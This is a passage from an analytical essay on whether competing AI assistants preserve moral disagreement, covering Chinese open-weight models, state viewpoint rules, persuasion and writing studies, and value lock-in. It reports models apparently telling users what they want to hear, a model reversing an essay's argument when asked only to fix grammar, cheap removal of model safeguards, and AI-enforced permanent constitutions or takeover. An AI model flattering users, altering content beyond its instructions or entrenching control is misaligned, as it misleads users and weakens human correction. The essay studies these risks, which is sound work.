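A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found that American companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least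 $5,000 to run.

This is real choice, and the usual market data don't show it. Both companies told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so the developers' revenue and website visits would not show how widely companies use the models. But the three companies in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) used the models for customer service, coding and stocktaking. An engineer who compares models by their price and their skill at summarising complaints has no reason to check their answers about digital minds.

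The number of open-weight models also exaggerates their variety. The newsletter Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated", although many more organisations release open models than sell leading closed ones. Alibaba said in early 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. Someone who adapts Qwen to answer questions about food deliveries probably won't change how it answers questions about machines, so on that subject thousands of versions might count as one system. The committees point out that companies can download, adapt and rename a model, then pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. A legislator could therefore consult three products with different names and get the same base model each time.

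Deliberately changing a model may be fairly cheap. The committees complain that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An animal-rights charity or a monastery could probably afford a similar amount to change how a model answers moral questions, but it would also need skilled people and a way to attract users.

### Pressure to restrict the choice

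The committees regard the spread of Chinese models as a danger. They compare it to American networks' purchases of cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. According to Smalley's article, the report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative.

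*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They were responding to a letter from the committees three months before the report came out. Decisions made in China could also reduce the supply of models. The committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large companies to negotiate separate terms. If nobody could get new models, the copies people already have would fall further behind each month.

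The security case for a ban may be sound, but how much a ban would reduce pluralism depends on how different the Chinese models are. The committees say that major Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, which suggests the models are similar. They also say that adopting a model brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", which suggests the models differ. Both could be true. A developer might copy an American model's general habits through distillation and then train its own model to give approved answers about Chinese politics. Such a model would differ from its American rivals mainly on the subjects that Beijing cares about. On digital minds it might give the same answers as they do, in which case banning it would deprive the legislator of very little variety.

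If American developers filled the gap with their own open-weight models, as the committees hope, customers might even gain independent suppliers. But the new models might not add a new point of view, because they would be trained on much the same text.

### Government rules about viewpoints

China regulates what AI systems can say. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that threatens state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample. Every company that serves the Chinese public must meet the same requirements, so competition between them can't produce open disagreement on the subjects the rules cover.

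The United States has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts models' answers. Companies may sell other models to everyone else, so the order restricts speech far less than the Chinese rules do. But training and testing a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a developer might instead change the version everyone uses.

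This kind of pressure could make models more alike within a country and more different between countries. Someone comparing answers from Washington and Beijing would see plenty of disagreement, but people in each city would mostly see one side of it. DeepSeek had about 1 per cent of American visits in October 2026, and ChatGPT had less than a fifth of Chinese visits to the seven assistants in September.

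Both governments' rules concern subjects that people already fight about, where a shared error would at least have known opponents. Neither set of rules mentions the welfare of machines, but if a government later decided that talk of suffering machines was ideological, it would already have the means to discourage it.

### Choosing a supplier and choosing a viewpoint

Some developers try to serve people whose values differ from those of the largest companies. Besides the Catholic and Jewish assistants described earlier, Saudi Arabia's Humain launched an Arabic assistant in 2025 that it promoted as respecting Islamic values. The same year, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model they trained from scratch on openly documented data. Singapore's SEA-LION, made for the languages and cultures of South-East Asia, is less independent because its developers have built successive versions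 on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

Far fewer people use assistants built for a faith or a national culture than use the leading assistants. Momentic's list covers general-purpose assistants with about 50 million or more monthly visits, and none of the seven on it was built for either. Demand may be low, or people may not know these alternatives exist. Customers do sometimes act on their values. The American Bazaar reports that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. But they were objecting to what the company had done, and someone who switched to Gemini might get the same answer about machines as before.

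An assistant can also differ less from its competitors than its branding suggests, as Grok's answers to polarising factual statements did. The concentration index can overstate difference too, because it counts every supplier as a separate viewpoint. A measure of viewpoint concentration could instead add together the shares of all the assistants that give the same answer to a question before squaring them.

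Suppose ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all told people that nobody can harm a machine, while the other four assistants called the question open. Based on October's web visits, assistants giving the first answer would have 84.8 per cent of the traffic, and those giving the second about 15 per cent. The index would be about 7,400, equivalent to 1.3 equally popular answers. If only ChatGPT gave the first answer and the other six called the question open, the equivalent number would be almost two. If all seven gave the first answer, it would be one, whatever their market shares.

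Researchers could calculate this for many moral questions by asking each assistant the same questions repeatedly and weighting its answers by how many people use it. They would have to test the products people use, including search summaries and office assistants, because a company may give the same model different instructions in each. They would also have to include free versions, since Simon and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of people had paid access to AI.

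## Do people keep disagreeing once they rely on AI?

Even if every popular assistant gave the same answer about digital minds, people might refuse to accept it. Philosophers are a well-documented example of people who hold on to their views. The 2020 PhilPapers survey repeated 30 questions from a 2009 survey, so views at about 100 philosophy departments can be compared across eleven years. The largest change was a swing of 7.5 percentage points away from invariantism, the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Compatibilism about free will gained 3.5 points. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were below 2 points. Some individual changes may have cancelled out in these net figures, but the profession stayed about as divided on most of the questions.

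Religious and political communities also have their own authorities. A Catholic who hears from an assistant that nobody can harm a machine can ask a priest, and a party member can find out what the party's leaders think. This protects dissent as long as the priest and the party leaders don't get their answers from the same assistant.

Both surveys took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they show how well disagreement lasts when people argue mainly with other people. Their results are a baseline for judging AI's effect on disagreement.

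Disagreement can also survive in one place and disappear from another. What people privately believe may differ from what they write and say in public, and both may differ from the conclusions that institutions act on, such as the text of a law. For example, some British and Irish anaesthetists believed that newborns felt pain but hesitated to treat it. A legislature could also pass a law that denies machines any protection while 40 per cent of its members privately doubted it.

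### Conversations with AI and private beliefs

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether rival models shift people's views in different directions. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed policy proposals with the model, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated their support for the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

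The six models affected people in much the same way. Their effects differed significantly on only one of 12 topics, and that difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. But people did not come to agree with one another. The spread of their ratings, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from the change in the control group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed.

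Opinions can move a long way without becoming less spread out, so this finding is less reassuring for the pluralist than it looks. Suppose 90 legislators rate a bill, ten of them at each score from 0 to 8, and those who give it at least 5 vote for it. The bill fails by 50 votes to 40. If talking to an AI model raises every score by one point, the legislators disagree as much as before, but the bill passes by 50 votes to 40. Using six different models would not prevent this reversal if all six pushed scores in the same direction. In the experiment, individual ratings changed by about one point on average, but that average counts increases and decreases alike, so the net shift on a proposal could be much smaller.

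Hewitt and colleagues compared these shifts with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The models tended to move people in the same direction as the polls had. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call it encouraging that the models influenced people so similarly. It is encouraging if deliberation leads towards better answers, but if the citizens and experts all share a mistake, six models that have the same effect as deliberation will probably reproduce that mistake.

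The polls on American politics had also narrowed the gap between the parties, by 0.31 points, but the conversations with AI did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. If they are right, people kept disagreeing partly because the models did not challenge their views, whereas Mill's kind of correction requires people to hear the other side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that a single conversation with a chatbot could reduce polarisation, but the effect did not last.

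### How long persuasion lasts

Developers or campaigners could also instruct a model to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with several leading models and compared them with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had time to prepare and could earn large bonuses. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Among people who had opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

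AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart. This counts against the strong claim, because Mill's argument depends on undecided people favouring better reasons.

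Most of the effect faded, however. When 2,782 participants rated the same issues again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

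One conversation therefore leaves most people roughly where they started. But someone who relies on an assistant has hundreds of conversations with it. If each left a lasting shift of a tenth of a point, and the shifts added up, a hundred conversations would move that person 10 points. The experiments do not show whether the shifts add up.

Opinion surveys can also miss changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on what people did, and Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. People might keep their opinion about machines and still sign a petition that an assistant urged them to sign.

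### Have forecasters absorbed the models' mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro used forecasts of public events to look for AI's influence outside the laboratory. AI can lead human forecasters to make the same errors only if the models' errors are similar and people adopt them. Spiro first tested whether the models' errors are similar, and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical between human forecasters.

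The second test used 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, which could easily be chance.

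This is weak evidence that people resisted AI's influence. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. ChatGPT was about two months old at the start of the later period, and the predictions Spiro used came from more recent models. Metaculus forecasters also had good reason not to copy AI, because their combined forecasts were far more accurate than any model's. They also eventually find out who was right, unlike people who ask whether a machine can suffer.

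In the third test, Spiro compared the subjects on which the crowd and the models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the chances of events in largely the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. With only five subjects and about 60 later questions, the change could be due to chance. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases people already had, and warns that AI may make those biases harder to overcome.

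If that is right, AI could entrench an error without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 70 per cent of people believe that nobody can harm a machine, and without AI, 2 per cent of the believers would give up the view each year. After 25 years, 42 per cent of people would still hold it. If reassurance from AI assistants halved that rate, 54 per cent would still hold it, which is a majority. In either case, a researcher looking for people who had moved towards the models' answer would find none.

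### Writing with AI

Public argument can change even when private beliefs do not. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

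Readers who knew nothing about the AI rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. All three models changed these impressions in the same directions. In a follow-up study, warning writers that AI might make their opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more.

The writers also seemed more alike in confidence, because AI changed hesitant people's writing most. A debate among them would still have two sides, perhaps further apart than before, but much less visible doubt. Mill placed his hopes in undecided bystanders, but if every statement sounded equally certain, a legislator would have trouble finding colleagues who might still be open to persuasion.

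Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them to use AI. The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among those who had AI generate much of the text than among those who wrote without it. People chose how much to use AI, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The two studies may also be compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the model a position to express, and a model might exaggerate a position it is given but hedge without one.

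Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had changed the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly towards support for the cars. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude model told to edit only the grammar returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

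Whether people keep disagreeing depends largely on how they use AI. In the happiness study, people who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people who worked without it. Using more than one model may also help. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote short essays alone, with Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. When people used both, each model had its own role; for argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The average similarity between the ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 for those who worked alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

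A pluralist would hope for this result, but the differences are small, and the difference between using one assistant and two could be due to chance. The assistants' separate roles may also have mattered more than their separate developers. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, which may discourage them from using two when they aren't paid to.

### What reaches the people who decide

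An institution's decisions can stop reflecting disagreements that its members still have. Abdulhai and colleagues found signs of this at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that selects papers using researchers' reviews. Detection software classified 21 per cent of about 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated, although the rules forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI. On papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, the AI-generated ones gave scores about one point higher on average. They also gave less weight to clarity and significance and more to criteria such as reproducibility.

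The software may have misclassified some reviews, and reviewers could have kept their own views of what makes research good while submitting reviews based on different criteria. If each paper had four reviewers and AI use was spread evenly among them, about one paper in five would have at least two AI-generated reviews. An editor could easily mistake agreement between those reviews for agreement between independent experts.

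A legislature could lose dissent more completely, because it passes only one text. Suppose 1,000 people write to the committee about the bill on digital minds, and 100 object that machines may suffer. An official asks an assistant for the main points, and the summary leaves the objection out. The objectors still hold their view and have argued for it, but the committee acts on the summary. The objection would then be recorded only in the original letters, which someone would have to think to read. Courts deliberately preserve some disagreement by publishing dissenting opinions, which later judges can take up.

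### Feedback between models and users

AI could also narrow opinion by learning from people it has already influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people estimating a quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults an AI that learns from everyone's opinions. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from these more confident opinions, and the process repeats.

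Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight that the AI gives each person's opinion, and *b* the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues proved that if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

the group never settles on the true value and becomes ever more confident in some other one, although this could be close to the truth. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

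The general theorem covers any pattern of trust, so it applies to competing AIs. Suppose 100 people use one AI and all the weights are 0.15. The product is 2.25, so the group goes wrong. If five AIs each have their own 20 users, the product for each group is only 0.45, and every group finds the truth. But if everyone divides the same trust among all five AIs, and each AI learns from everyone, the product is 2.25 again. Competition helps in this model when rival AIs learn from different people, and AIs trained on much the same web pages largely don't. Philosophy also lacks the steady supply of measurements that leads groups below the threshold to the truth.

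Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people. The simulated people consulted an AI authority that could see everyone's opinions on contested topics taken from an online forum. On all four topics, their views gathered near one end of the scale. Real people may conform less than language models, and the simulated people had no friends, churches or political parties to consult.

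The evidence from real users is mixed. Over a year of conversations on a free chatbot site, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. In several cases the range began to narrow faster when a new version replaced an old one. Qiu and colleagues treat this as early evidence, because other changes over the same period could explain it. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor measure of what they believe.

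### Weeks of evidence about decades

Entrenchment would take far longer than any of these experiments. Sweden's sterilisation law, for example, lasted 42 years. The controlled trials of repeated AI use described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted between three and twelve weeks and mostly concerned people's feelings and relationships. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the effect of brief conversations remained, so it does not show what ten months of regular use would do.

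Small effects matter over such periods. In the example where AI halves the rate at which people abandon a mistaken view of machines, the difference is 0.7 percentage points after one year, too small for most experiments to detect, but 12 points after 25 years.

The participants in the persuasion and writing experiments were adults, most of whom would have formed many of their opinions before using AI. In the PhilPapers surveys, support for some views grew more in philosophy departments than among the individuals who answered both times, and younger philosophers often favoured these views. This suggests that a profession can change because newcomers think differently, even if its existing members hardly change their minds. If AI does narrow disagreement in philosophy, the effect may appear first among people who learned the subject with an AI assistant, and studies of their teachers would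 miss it.

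## Can an error become entrenched while many systems compete?

Suppose rival assistants give the legislator conflicting answers about digital minds, the objections reach the committee, and people keep disagreeing for decades. That is nearly everything a pluralist hopes for, but a mistaken law could still become entrenched, either because the disagreement never leads to correction or because the plurality ends.

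*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson's 2022 review of a book by William MacAskill, distinguishes two ways for values to stop changing. In the first, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and prevents anyone from departing from them. In the second, groups with different values compete, and the values that help their holders win become the most common. Pluralism is an obvious defence against a takeover, but the second process works through competition.

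### When the mistaken answer pays

Suppose 90 per cent of customers use AI advisers that take machine suffering seriously, and 10 per cent use advisers that deny it. Companies that own AI systems prefer the denial because it makes those systems cheaper to use. If the ratio of the second group to the first grows by 10 per cent a year, the second group will make up 55 per cent of the market after 25 years and 93 per cent after 50. This can happen without better arguments for the denial and without any company having a monopoly.

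In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that companies will train AIs not to claim rights, so that the companies can keep owning the AIs and the income from their work. He also thinks companies will want models whose moral judgments are predictable, conventional and uncontroversial, so they are unlikely to build AIs that are uncertain about morality and try to find out what is good. Every developer has these motives, so adding more developers would do little to offset them.

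Ideas also compete for believers. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility of "epistemic black holes", ideas so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them and then stop looking further. They don't estimate how likely this is. They also describe how selection could favour good values, since altruists who care about the distant future may save more and end up owning more. But people who serve a misguided ideology can be just as patient.

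In these cases people notice the disagreement, but profit or catchiness decides the outcome, so the premise that disagreement leads to correction fails. The pluralist can reply that selection is slow and some dissenters remain. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations could regulate competition. In the example, 7 per cent of customers still have a dissenting adviser after 50 years, which may be enough for the weak claim. But after a century at the same rate, fewer than one in a thousand would have one.

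### Rival blocs with permanent answers

Governments could also fix an answer on purpose, and MacAskill explains how in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. A government would train a highly capable AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AI control of the police and military robots. It would store copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroyed one, and reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions had not drifted from their purpose.

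*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that it would be technically feasible for institutions like this to competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It does not predict that anyone will do this. Swedish voters and officials eventually stopped supporting their sterilisation law, but an AI built in 1934 to enforce the law as its drafters understood it would have had no reason to stop.

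Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change, and old software stops working properly even though nobody has altered it. Reloading the original AI is meant to prevent such drift, but it might not be enough if the world changed so much that the original could not determine how to apply its instructions, for example to a kind of mind its makers never imagined.

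MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AI matches human abilities, which would end plurality. But even without a dominant power, individual countries could make their own constitutions permanent. If new technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer, the balance of power between these countries could last indefinitely. The premise that plurality lasts would then be true, but errors inside each country would still go uncorrected.

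Rival countries could also bind one another by treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, and that both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the damage of conflict. Suppose two blocs each hesitate to protect machines for fear of becoming poorer than the other. If they signed a treaty never to give machines rights, it would remove that fear and make the mistake permanent in both.

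The pluralist's best answer is that a divided world limits how far any one mistake can spread. Suppose three equal blocs each have an independent 40 per cent chance of settling on the wrong answer. The chance that all three are wrong is about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single world government. The chance that at least one is wrong rises to 78 per cent. The average share of the world living under the mistake is 40 per cent in either case, so division makes total failure much rarer without reducing the expected amount of error. A bloc that got the answer right could show the others that protecting machines was affordable, or pay them to protect machines.

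Borders may not contain a mistake about machines well, though, because computing can move to wherever it is cheapest. If one of the three blocs offered digital minds no protection and attracted 80 per cent of the world's AI work for that reason, 80 per cent of them would live under the mistaken law, even though the other two blocs had avoided the mistake.

Paying other blocs to protect machines also has a weakness. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that someone can extort concessions from people who care about a group by threatening to mistreat it. A bloc that cared nothing for machines could create some just to threaten them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the value of trade between moral views, but say they have not studied the problem in depth.

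### Assistants that protect their users' opinions

Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people may use AI the same way. They might want help with moral reflection only if it never questions, for example, their religion or the priority of human interests. A legislator who told an assistant to assume that machines are tools would get competent help with a bill and no objection to it. Most rival assistants would probably follow the same instruction, so switching between them would make little difference.

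Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would see no sense in open-ended reflection on what is good, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or dislike the person they might become. Hearing the arguments for it may not help either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare presenting them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

MacAskill thinks people will probably one day be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could become incapable of doubting their religion. Other people might face social pressure to make their disgust at a condemned opinion permanent. Some of these choices would leave people unwilling to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire.

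Disagreement can last without leading to correction. If a thousand communities all refuse to reconsider, a thousand views survive, and a pluralist could point out that this protects dissenters too. But the majority that passed the law also refuses to reconsider, so the surviving dissent doesn't change its mind.

In the past, the majority view could change because people died and others with different views replaced them. Suppose 60 per cent of people hold a mistaken view, and each year 2 per cent of the population dies and is replaced by newcomers, 40 per cent of whom hold it. Even if nobody ever changes their mind, the view loses its majority after 35 years. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may partly depend on this kind of replacement, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Majorities would stop changing this way if people lived indefinitely, or if they could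 design their successors to agree with them.

### Acts that nobody can reverse

Some decisions take effect before those who object can stop them. MacAskill calculates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light would take minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. The craft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build up an industry on arrival. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could hold them permanently, and MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that this will generally happen. A company that regarded machines as tools could then fill distant systems with digital workers even if every other company and government objected.

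Competition can make such acts more likely. If each of ten powers independently has a 2 per cent chance of taking an irreversible step in a given decade, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. The outcome depends on whichever actor is most reckless or mistaken, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Pluralists can answer that rivals can also deter one another, whereas a mistaken world government would meet no resistance. But if the step is launching spacecraft at nearly the speed of light, deterrence works only before launch, because nothing sent later could catch up.

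MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen, but he thinks their combined likelihood is high enough to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Hanson doubts that any AI project will pull so far ahead. Whether plurality lasts may therefore depend more on how evenly AI progress is spread than on how people argue about philosophy.

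### Would a thousand constitutions help?

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each leading developer build many kinds of AI from many constitutions. It argues that this diversification reduces risk, increases political legitimacy, unlocks "emergent value" and avoids value lock-in.

The argument from risk resembles the case for spreading investments. If one constitution contains a moral mistake, AIs built on others may not share it. Variety helps with mistakes that come from the constitutions, but not with those that come from something all the AIs share. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that a thousand AIs are little better than one if training gives them all strange, unintended goals that differ only slightly. For the number of AIs to help, at least some of them would have to really want people to flourish.

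As for legitimacy, more people would probably find an AI that reflected their values if many systems competed. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares how 23 types of leading model and 1,649 Americans ranked safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each value was the top priority of fewer than a third of the people. Two hypothetical models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would serve people better than all 23 existing types, reducing the average gap between what people wanted and the best model available by 47 per cent. A few well-chosen constitutions might therefore provide most of the benefit of a thousand. But an assistant devoted to honesty and one devoted to autonomy could both sincerely tell the legislator that nobody can harm a machine.

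A company that wrote a thousand constitutions would still decide which thousand to write. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) argues that constitutions written by AI companies leave the companies' own power unchecked. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to meet the democratic demands of such powerful technology, but leaves its precise design to further analysis. Letting such a council choose the constitutions would be more democratic, but if it reflected public opinion, it might leave out an unpopular view that later turned out to be right.

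"Emergent value" presumably means benefits that a varied population of AIs would have but its individual members would not. Singer and Garzino Demo expect such benefits from varied groups of agents and complain that developers still build and test models one at a time. Whether a thousand constitutions would produce such groups or avoid lock-in depends on whether they change how an AI reasons or only how it talks.

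Giving a thousand AIs different constitutions might not make their errors independent, because developers use constitutions in post-training and all the AIs could share one pretrained model. *Positive Alignment* (2026) instead recommends diverse base models, which communities then adapt, to prevent a monoculture "at the source". If the errors of one developer's thousand AIs were as correlated as those of the three Gemini models that Hossain and colleagues tested (0.40), the AIs would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent opinions.

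*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a model trained on a constitution learns which answers count as compliant, not what the constitution means. A constitution that requires both helpfulness and harmlessness does not settle what to do when they conflict, so the model learns a way of weighing them during training that even its designers can't see. If this is right, the differences between a thousand AIs might have little to do with the differences between their constitutions. The argument is mainly philosophical, though, and people also learn principles partly from examples.

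The closest experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), compared a model trained on principles that members of the public helped write with one trained on its developer's principles. The two did equally well at language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias, and on contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively where the other refused to answer. The choice of principles can therefore change more than a model's tone, but the experiment did not test whether the two models found different flaws in an argument.

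Having models write the constitutions might add some variety. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) analysed 627 clauses from 40 constitutions drafted by models from several developers. The constitutions shared a common core, much of which also appears in human constitutions, but each family of models emphasised different themes. DeepSeek's models, for example, wrote a lot about "existential integrity". These differences could lead one adviser to raise a question that others overlook, but a mistake in the common core would appear in every draft.

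A developer could test whether different constitutions lead AIs to judge arguments independently. It could train one group of AIs on constitutions that differed only in tone, and another on constitutions that told them to reason from different starting points, such as individual welfare, promises or social roles. It could then give both groups philosophical arguments with known flaws. If AIs in the second group missed the same flaws as each other as often as those in the first, the constitutions would have changed how the AIs expressed themselves without making their judgments independent.

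AIs that argued for different views would give the weak claim some support, whether or not they had reached those views independently. For example, one constitution could require an AI to argue that machines can suffer, which would keep that view available. But a larger choice of AIs would also make it easier for people to find one that never challenged them. A legislator choosing among a thousand assistants could pick the one whose constitution described machines as tools. Unless developers also showed people answers from AIs they had not chosen, the proposal would support the premise that systems reach different conclusions more than the premise that disagreement corrects mistakes.

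Governments could also limit the variety among models. According to Lawfare, the US government has used the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, as well as its rules for what agencies may buy, to influence models' values. Lawfare suggests that written constitutions give the government another way to intervene. But written constitutions are also easier for everyone to inspect, including critics, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that stating principles openly makes a model's values easier to audit and revise.

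### Keeping decisions open

No arrangement of advisers guarantees the right answer, so MacAskill, like Williams, wants major new laws to expire unless people renew them. He would apply the same rule to new institutions. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The deadline could also depend on how much computation had taken place, because if AIs did centuries' worth of thinking every year, 20 calendar years would be far too long to wait.

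Temporary agreements can also be easier to reach. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks this approach especially suits AI rights and the use of space, because nobody yet knows enough to settle them.

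An expiry date wouldn't help if the legislator's bill simply left out protections for machines, because they would be as unprotected after it expired as before. To force a decision, the law would have to make something valuable depend on renewal, such as companies' right to own AI systems. The companies would then have to persuade the legislature to renew that right every ten or 20 years, whereas otherwise the machines' defenders would have to find a majority for protections. This would be expensive if machines feel nothing, and MacAskill warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could make it harder for people to keep control of them.

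Renewal also depends on voters being able to change their minds. If they had fixed their beliefs, or designed the next generation to share them, every vote would have the same result. Those in power could also use each term to make the next one more secure. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Expiry dates are therefore most useful early, while opponents can still win a vote.

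Delaying an irreversible act can serve the same purpose as putting an expiry date on a reversible one. MacAskill suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, perhaps with an exception for science. Such a rule might meet little resistance now, because few governments expect such travel soon. It would give objectors a chance to be heard before a launch, but it would work only if every power able to launch obeyed it.

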